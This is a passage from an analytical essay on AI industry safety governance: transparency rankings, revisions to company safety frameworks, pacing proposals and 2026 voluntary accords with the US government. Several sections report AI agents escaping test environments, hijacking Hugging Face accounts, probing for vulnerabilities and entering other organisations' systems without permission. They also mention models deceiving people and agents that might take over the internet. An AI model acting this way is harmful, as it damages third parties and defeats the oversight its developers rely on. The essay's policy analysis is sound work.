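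However, answering the survey is one of the indicators, and the answers can supply evidence for others. Filling it in may be the easiest way for a company to raise its grade, so the response rate is a poor measure of whether the index makes companies more careful.

Companies' responses to specific recommendations are more informative. In December 2025 the institute advised Meta to answer the survey, disclose more about its tests and sign the European Union's code of practice. Meta answered the survey, did more testing and rose from sixth place to fourth, but it still declined to sign the code. Anthropic had promised to publish its whistleblower policy and did so by the next edition. The panel found that over the same period the four leading American developers had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous.

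The companies made several easy improvements but backed away from the promise that could set them back most in a race with competitors. This is about what one would expect from a nudge. Even the improvements may have had other causes, as the institute notes that companies were updating their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

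Researchers at Stanford University run an older ranking that scores companies out of 100 based only on what they disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build products on. It covers training data, computing power, risks and how people use the models.

In the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in 2023, the top companies out of ten scored between 47 and 54, and the lowest scored 12. Rishi Bommasani, who also helped score companies on the White House commitments, said in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* that he hoped the comparison would motivate companies to improve. Scores rose at first, and all eight companies that the researchers scored again in May 2024 had improved, by 19 points on average. The gains ranged from 1 point for OpenAI to 50 for AI21 Labs.

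The improvement did not last. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) reported that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

Part of the drop comes from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) replaced some indicators and made others stricter. The 13 companies it scored included Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time. Measuring how much less open the industry had become would require scoring the companies' 2024 disclosures by the 2025 rules. Until then, the 18-point fall is a poor measure of whether the ranking works, as the earlier rise was.

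Such changes have less effect on the spread between companies, since all 13 faced the same questions. Stanford University (2025) describes three groups, which scored around 75, 35 and 15, with IBM at the top. Stanford HAI concludes that openness depends mainly on how much each company chooses to value it, not on industry-wide incentives. If publishing the ranking put strong pressure on every company, the lowest scorers should have moved closer to the leaders by the third edition.

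A more open company is not necessarily a safer one, because disclosure helps outsiders find problems but does not fix them. Unlike OpenAI and Google DeepMind, xAI publishes the standing instructions that steer its chatbot, Grok. It started doing so after unauthorised changes to those instructions led Grok to censor political content and, in a second incident, to make racially charged statements. The Future of Life Institute nevertheless gave xAI a failing grade in 2026, partly because people had used Grok to produce sexual images of minors.

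Rankings may work mainly by helping people who already want to put pressure on companies. Wang and colleagues cite Kogen's study of an older index that grades technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights. After interviewing people at 11 companies and 14 campaign groups, Kogen concluded that the index gave social movements clear, newsworthy information they could use. AI scorecards could give similar help to investors and to officials who buy AI systems, both of whom can withhold money.

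The scorers could also test their own influence. With 37 indicators and nine companies, the Future of Life Institute makes more than 300 assessments in each edition. It could pick some of the shortcomings it finds at random to publicise heavily, leave the others in the appendix, and check a year later which the companies had fixed. A few hundred shortcomings might be enough to show whether publicity makes a difference.

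## How companies changed their own safety rules under competition

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish dated versions of their safety frameworks, so readers can easily see what changed, though the reasons are harder to establish. A company may relax a rule because keeping it would put it at a disadvantage against competitors, or because it has learned from experience that the rule was bad.

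### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorted models into levels of danger and required stronger safeguards at each higher level. Its central promise, quoted in PC Gamer, was to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's models advanced faster than its safety procedures.

Anthropic could rewrite its safety policy, and the October 2024 version let it lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections. Many outsiders still read the policy as a commitment to stop even if nobody else did.

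Anthropic dropped the commitment in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026), which attributes the change to "a collective action problem". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", and promises to stay in line with them only when it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

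The difference between Anthropic's own plans and the industry-wide recommendation matters most for AI that speeds up AI research. If AI doubles the rate of progress, Anthropic plans to log and analyse all its critical development work, pursue ambitious security research, and publish a risk report that at least one outside expert has reviewed. The more demanding industry-wide recommendation is that a developer should be able to make a strong argument that even the best-resourced governments could not cause a catastrophe by stealing the model. Anthropic does not promise to hold back a model until it can make that argument.

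This threshold may already be close. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The policy uses a slightly different baseline, the speed Anthropic would expect if AI were not contributing much to the research.

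Anthropic spoke more bluntly to the press, citing "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider quoted by Firstpost. One of its executives told TIME, according to Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

By Anthropic's own account, competition was a reason for the change. The argument is partly right, since in Gan's model a developer acting alone that almost stops its capability research achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would. But Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses and reckless ones overtake it, had not yet arisen. Anthropic also can't have discovered the collective action problem through experience, because Askell and colleagues described it in 2019, four years before Anthropic made the promise.

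Anthropic did learn that its tests could not always show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Two weeks before version 3.0 of its safety rules, it decided that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". A rule that depends on a threshold works badly if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. But the timing also fits the less flattering explanation that Anthropic changed its old rules because they were about to become burdensome.

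### Smaller amendments

Anthropic had relaxed its rules before, in October 2024, when it extended the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. It made the change after reviewing the policy's first year, and it reported several lapses: it had completed one round of tests three days late, had left basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability out of some tests, and in one area had not established the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed little risk, and outsiders would probably not have found them if it had not disclosed them.

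Anthropic's May 2025 amendment to its safety rules is harder to explain as learning. The company's stricter security standard required it to protect models from theft, but not by certain insiders, and the amendment widened that exception. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it put under the standard. Anthropic called the change minor, and it may have been, but the timing invites suspicion because the company changed the standard just before it had to meet it.

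The policy's main revisions did not all point the same way:

| Version | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of three | Looser |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for models that could help governments build weapons of mass destruction | Stricter |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard covers fewer insiders | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No duty to pause, but regular risk reports and public safety goals | Looser on pausing, stricter on disclosure |
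| 3.2, April 2026 | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Stricter |

The trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic, helps choose its directors. Most of the stricter rules require Anthropic to reveal more or let others check its work, while the looser ones removed duties that could have delayed a model. A company under competitive pressure would accept disclosure, which takes little time, and avoid delay. Simple learning would not obviously produce the same pattern.

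### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI (2023) rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical after accounting for safeguards. The company could release only models rated medium or below, and could continue developing only those rated high or below.

OpenAI replaced this system in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing a "high risk" model after taking steps to reduce the danger, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above medium. The change is smaller than it sounds because the old ratings described the risk that remained after safeguards, while the new ones describe what a model could do without them. A highly capable model with good safeguards might have scored medium under the old system, and so could have been released under either.

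OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced a clause under which OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed and conclude that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the decision and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

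The reasoning behind OpenAI's clause is that once a dangerous system is available elsewhere, strict safeguards on OpenAI's own model prevent less harm. This is plausible for a model that helps people build weapons, because a criminal can use the rival's model instead. It is less convincing for a model that might escape human control, because a second such model adds to the risk of disaster. The clause's conditions are stricter than a simple right to match the competition, but OpenAI alone decides whether it has met them. If two companies had such clauses and each needed to stay only slightly safer than the other, both could end up with much weaker safeguards than they started with.

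OpenAI said that the new version of its Preparedness Framework had a sharper focus and stronger requirements for reducing risk. An independent review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new version clearer and praised it for covering the risk that models might misbehave when OpenAI used them internally. But it judged that the framework was not "much of a commitment", because it did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked. OpenAI also removed persuasion and manipulation from the risks it tested for under the framework, and turned to monitoring and rules for users instead.

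If a model reaches the critical level, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that its upcoming model, Astra, might have reached that level in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped many of Astra's training runs and tests but continued those that met new security requirements. The framework's wording allows this, since OpenAI decides what counts as an adequate safeguard. Still, the company accepted delays and higher costs, including monitoring that used about 20% as much computing power as the work it was monitoring.

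### Google DeepMind's additions

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, already gave the company an alternative to pausing deployment or development. If a model came close to a dangerous capability before the right protections were ready, the company would either pause or introduce extra measures, such as more precise tests.

Version 2, in February 2025, added that Google's adoption of these measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. This goes further than OpenAI's clause in one respect, because it can apply even if no rival has released something dangerous. Google DeepMind (2025) also said it would "aim to share information" with governments if a model posed a serious risk that the company had not dealt with. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, the current version requires an internal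 body to approve a written case for a model's safety before wide release.

Google DeepMind has mostly added to its framework. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), by Flynn, King and Dragan, announced a third version that covers more kinds of risk, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI had dropped a similar category five months earlier. Both companies described their revisions as improvements, so at least one of them was probably mistaken or had other motives.

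A fourth version, 3.1, followed in April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls it an improvement, particularly for its higher security standard, but says that the new section on governance is thin and that the framework still relies on Google's own judgement. Google's revisions therefore look more like learning than Anthropic's do, although Google also had less to take back because its first version promised less.

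### Releases that came before safety work

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. In 2023 it had promised the White House that it would publish such reports for all significant new public models. Google said that the release was "experimental" and that the report would follow when the model became generally available. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its promises, and Google replied that it had kept them.

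Google's report was three weeks late. This is a small failure, and Google may have completed the tests on time. Google thought it could report later because it had labelled the model "experimental", but people were already using the model, and the label did not limit who could be harmed. Google gained those three weeks without having to amend its framework.

A more damaging case came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face and other organisations. Months earlier, two employees had emailed executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a *New York Times* investigation that Marcus (2026) reproduces in part in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models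 could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures.

OpenAI also had technical warnings. CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) reports that the agents had taken over user accounts on the site and looked for vulnerabilities as early as May. OpenAI's own investigation found that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping from tests (Sabin, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, 2026).

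This is stronger evidence of commercial pressure than any rewritten clause, because the executives gave the release date as their reason. The *Times* saw the messages but relied on the employees for its account of what happened next. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to training and tests it had not covered before, but only after the models had attacked other organisations.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

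The attack changed what AI companies were willing to say about the speed of AI development. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the American government to help create a way to slow it down if necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Both companies endorsed the letter within hours.

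Amodei set out his own plan on 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was his fear that agents as badly behaved as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

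He had opposed a pause in 2023 because he thought researchers would have learned little from the weak models of the time. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so an extra year or two would now give researchers something useful to study. The plan has three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
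2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law would otherwise prevent them from coordinating.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic committed alone only to the first step, which does not slow anything down. That step could make a later promise to slow down believable. In the formal models of pacing, such promises are hard to believe because developers can hide their progress.

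According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft reacted favourably within hours to the idea of a joint slowdown. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that developers train their models on, disagreed, and Washington called the idea a hoax. The executives' support committed them to little while no joint slowdown existed.

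In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors at the time. In a shorter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he added that bank supervisors, Amodei's model for his evaluators, are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

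Amodei believes that a company can also improve its rivals by example, which he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he describes asking new employees who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice.

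There is some evidence that one company's safety rules encourage others to adopt their own. OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind followed five months later. But a company that drops a commitment can also discourage others from making it. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* asks why any other company should promise to pause if Anthropic can't. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also objects that job candidates may praise whatever they think Anthropic wants praised. He adds that a company that stays in front to set an example pushes its rivals to go faster, which Amodei partly admits.

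### How much companies have slowed down

In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in one stage of training for its latest models intended for release, and said its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. Anthropic then revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents in which its models took unauthorised actions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

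No specific incident prompted Anthropic's next steps. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. The teams doing this work had already found and fixed over 18,000 security problems.

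Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models, though safety researchers can use it immediately. Its CEO, Amodei, wants the law to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter voluntary wait to pressure from investors and competitors.

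Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that keeping Anthropic's 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. He estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used.

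Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's researchers would keep working during it. He thinks this slightly understates the effect, and all his figures are midpoints of wide ranges. If a company working at twice last year's speed stopped completely for six weeks, it would still make as much progress that year as in 92 weeks at last year's speed.

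Amodei defends the six-week delay as substantial, since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. They can both be right, because six weeks may be a real sacrifice for a company in a close race and still make little difference to when dangerous AI arrives.

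### Pressure from staff and shareholders

Some employees have concluded that they can't change their companies from within. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #81*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, stayed at the company. He put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models to be low-risk.

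David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October. He called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026) by Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded employees to quit too in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026).

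Departures could influence companies through competition for staff, as in Amodei's "race to the top". But if only the most cautious people leave, those who remain will be less likely to object to the next shortcut. Staying helps only if managers listen. The two OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring acted as conscientious insiders should, but the tests went ahead. Legal protection for whistleblowers would give such employees an alternative to silence or resignation.

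Anthropic's initial public offering on 19 November 2026 raised $81 billion and put new pressure on the company. Before the sale, it had told investors that its potential market exceeded $30 trillion. Karpf took the listing as a sign of Anthropic's priorities, since Amodei was worried enough to call for a slowdown but not enough to postpone the sale. Shareholders who paid for rapid growth can sell if a delay threatens it. Many employees also own shares, so a falling price could make them less willing to support caution.

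Investors' first reaction did not support this. On the day that Amodei announced the training delay, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9%, to $106.45. Other news may have moved the price, and investors may have liked the promise of better security or doubted that a six-week delay would cost the company much. A longer delay that let a rival take its customers would be a harder test. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh a public purpose against profit but does not force them to put the public purpose first when the two conflict.

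### Telling erosion from learning

A company's stated reasons for changing its safety rules are weak evidence, because it would call the change an improvement whether it had learned something or was giving in to pressure. The history of the decision is more useful. People at Anthropic had been pushing for the 2026 rewrite for about a year, so it was probably not a hasty response to one model. Internal documents from that year would support the learning explanation if they were mainly about unreliable tests, or the pressure explanation if they were mainly about what rivals were about to release.

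Outside evaluators could also check whether each model released under version 3 would have met the requirements of version 2.2. METR could do this because Anthropic has given it access to staff and internal data. If most models would have passed, the old rules were not holding Anthropic back, and competition is a poor explanation for dropping them. If several would have failed, readers could judge whether the failures concerned paperwork or real dangers.

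Companies could make the two explanations easier to separate by announcing in advance what kind of evidence would lead them to relax a rule. They could also delay any looser rule until after the next major release, so that it would not apply to a model that was already nearly finished. A company that relaxed a rule because it had learned something would lose little by waiting. Such a delay would have prevented Anthropic's insider amendment of May 2025 from applying to the release of Claude Opus 4.

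If Anthropic's explanation for version 3.0 is right and only its rivals' behaviour prevents it from promising more, its commitments should become stricter once the other leading developers credibly accept the same limits. Its training delay will provide an earlier test. Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety and security by January. A decision to start on time will be more credible if the company first publishes what would make it wait longer.

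## The voluntary agreements of 2026 between AI companies and governments

Anthropic has said that it could promise more if the other leading developers accepted the same limits. Governments are well placed to bring rivals together to agree on such limits. In 2026 several of the largest AI companies signed a joint document with Donald Trump in September and, in December, another that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. Before either document was signed, the American government made a more specific request, asking developers for access to their new models before other outsiders got them.

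### Early access for the government

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed the executive order "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". He had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).

The order told officials to develop classified tests of how capable AI models are at hacking and other cyber tasks, and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet it, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Officials also had to design a voluntary scheme, and Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* lists its three parts. A developer can ask whether its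 model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get it next. According to Pillsbury's summary, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which could be before its public release, though some accounts describe them as the last month before that release.

Earlier drafts of the order allowed the government 90 days. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance called the cut to 30 days "a minor win for the tech industry". He added that companies still feared the voluntary system would become mandatory. The order is worded to prevent this. According to Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*, it states that it creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance,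 or permitting requirement" for new models.

Lawyers advised their clients to plan for the scheme anyway. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggested that developers consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days. It also said the scheme could become the basis for more substantial oversight. A month matters because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, although a company could use the time to finish its own preparations.

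*The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that White House officials went through the finished framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August. The officials did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who could see it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

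Keeping the tests secret may be justified, because a developer that knew them could train its model to stay just below the threshold. But if the threshold and the terms are both secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has failed to submit a model it should have.

### The export controls on Anthropic's models

Ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic received a letter issued under the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It told the company to shut off two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone. The controls stayed in place for almost three weeks, until Anthropic promised extra safeguards (*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, 2026). Fable 5 became available again on 1 July (Addington, *U.S. Lifts Export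 Controls on Anthropic AI Models*, 2026).

Governments normally use export controls to keep goods and technical knowledge from foreigners. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the State Department and the National Security Council, treats the letter to Anthropic as an unprecedented use of these controls. No one has reported that OpenAI received such a letter, but it initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. By the end of June, critics were attacking the restrictions on both companies, according to *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (Combs, 2026).

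Conner's title calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. A developer can still formally refuse to let the government test its model, but it would be refusing officials who have recently taken a competitor's best products off the market. Few boards would risk the same treatment to save 30 days, so OpenAI's choice in June was voluntary in little more than a formal sense.

Ayres and Braithwaite might have recognised the export controls as a "benign big gun", a penalty so severe that the regulator can stay polite. In their theory, a company must also know what it has done wrong and how to regain the regulator's trust. The testing framework did not exist when Lutnick's letter arrived, so Anthropic can't have broken it and had to negotiate a way to regain that trust. Unwritten rules also make it hard for a government to show that it treats companies alike. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution"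 crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes Amodei as a "MAGA bogeyman". Other developers could reasonably wonder whether the government penalised Anthropic for a dangerous model or for an unpopular executive.

It is also unclear how often the government could use this power. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. A longer shutdown would have sent Anthropic's customers to its rivals without making the capability scarcer. Still, the administration got extra safeguards before it backed down.

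The power is also poorly suited to enforcing most of what developers promise in their safety frameworks. An export control can keep foreigners away from a model, but it can't make a company run a test or hire an auditor, and the company could go on training the model with American staff. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, presents the episode as further evidence that companies need a more stable regulatory system. Short and Toffel's finding that explicit threats made promises less reliable suggests another reason for such a system, because a government that relies on threats may get access to models without making developers much more careful.

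### What six companies signed in September

The agreement of 29 September is headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026), which quotes much of the text. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

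The text has fewer than 400 words. Trump signed it with Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Amodei of Anthropic. More than 30 people sat at the table, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), but only those six executives signed. Microsoft, which develops its own models and owns stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, did not sign. Amazon, another developer, did not sign either, although both companies had accepted the 2023 White House commitments. No foreign developer signed.

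The companies agreed that anyone who trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as deployment. They cover areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack into other systems "in unintended ways".
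2. An internal team makes sure that these controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The clause about hacking responds to the summer's incidents. Mascellino counts four cases, all reported by Anthropic, in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, as well as incidents at OpenAI and Meta. Those models were being tested at the time, so applying the controls before release makes sense.

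The third layer is weaker than it looks because the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they should do. An honest auditor could therefore approve weak controls that worked as designed. In the Gujarat trial, auditors compared a factory's chimney emissions with a legal limit that the factory had not chosen. The accord sets no such limit for AI models. It also does not define "independent", so a developer can pick and pay its own auditor.

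The accord names no penalty or regulator. It also sets no limit on how fast a company may develop AI, so in Gan's model the race stays as fast as before. Its last paragraph says that it may eventually make sense to turn the four steps into law, but nobody in power showed any urgency about doing so. Trump had promised earlier that day never to "stifle the growth" of the technology. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported that the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier congressional report. If companies regulate themselves to head off a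 law, as Maxwell and colleagues theorise, they need to offer least when a law seems this unlikely.

The companies' commitments may have included little that was new. Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already taking some of these steps in some form, or had promised to. If all six companies have well-run internal controls a year from now, that would be good news, but it would not show that the accord was the cause.

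### The deadlines set in December

At the signing, Trump said that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". The committee became the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It met the six signatories on 3 December, and that evening the White House published a set of dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The right-hand column is a judgement about what outsiders would be able to see from each.

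| Deadline | Commitment | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Little, since a company can rename an existing team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if the company gives it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | The announcement |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | Nothing, unless the company publishes them |
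| 31 January 2027 | Aim for a compliance review by an independent committee of directors | That the committee met, if the company reports it |

The dates are an improvement on the September text, which had none. The Seoul deadline probably worked partly because everyone could see which companies had missed it, but here only the roadmap is necessarily public.

The order of the steps is also odd, because each company hires an auditor a month before it has to have standards for the auditor to check. The board committee meets a month after the auditor arrives, when there may be few findings to discuss, so its first review will probably rest on what managers say. Even that meeting is only a goal, which the companies "will aim to" hold, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

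Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. The published terms don't require a company to release the results, report a bad result to the government, or explain why it replaced an auditor. They also don't specify how much access the auditor gets. An auditor who can only read policy documents will learn far less than one who can test an unreleased model, but either audit would count as an independent assessment under the accord.

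In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one. The 2023 commitments had the same gap, as O'Brien and Miller reported at the time.

Politics may explain the timing of the five dated steps. In September, Congress was at an impasse. By December, the Democrats had won control of the next Congress and lawmakers were preparing for new debates about AI safety. Maxwell and colleagues' theory predicts that companies will promise more as a law becomes more likely, and the increase from no dated steps to five fits that prediction. Alternatively, the task force may have needed two months to get organised. If the theory is right and a serious bill advances in 2027, the companies will probably offer something more demanding, such as published audits.

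### Supporters and critics

The people who signed the accord made modest claims for it. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called it "a start", and Amodei added that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". Musk said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". That description is reasonable because the companies will meet to write their own industry's standards, though it is a little unfair given that the third layer brings in outsiders.

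David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, was much more enthusiastic and called the meeting "the Bretton Woods of Super Intelligence", after the 1944 conference at which 44 countries planned the post-war financial system. That conference created the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, which had staff, money and a treaty behind them, while the accord so far has a task force and a list of dates.

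Londoño (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives a more measured endorsement in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. He considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing AI unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord tries to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, which includes finding better ways to make models safe. That freedom is the best argument for such a short text, because evaluators are still working out how to test for dangerous behaviour, and a company can adopt a better method without waiting for legislators to amend a statute.

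Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, rejected the whole approach. He thinks the "only way" to reduce the harm is legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" that push developers into unsafe decisions while the public suffers the consequences. The formal models mostly support his diagnosis, because the accord changes neither the reward for finishing first nor the penalty for neglecting safety. "Only" may be too strong, since audits could also support a joint slowdown if they covered unreleased models and rivals learned the results, but the accord doesn't require either condition.

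The French lawyer Eric Barbry asked who would punish a company that ignored the principles, and said that an audit would not stop a model from breaking into a computer. But he told AFP that voluntary codes "cannot simply be brushed aside" when demands for regulation are growing. Eight days before the signing, more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, had called for mandatory testing and independent reviews of the most advanced models. The United States, Britain, China, Russia and France did not join them.

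Public promises have some force under American law because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. A developer that advertised an independent audit it had never commissioned would risk such action. However, Duball noted that Trump left out the commission when he named the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, listing only the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA.

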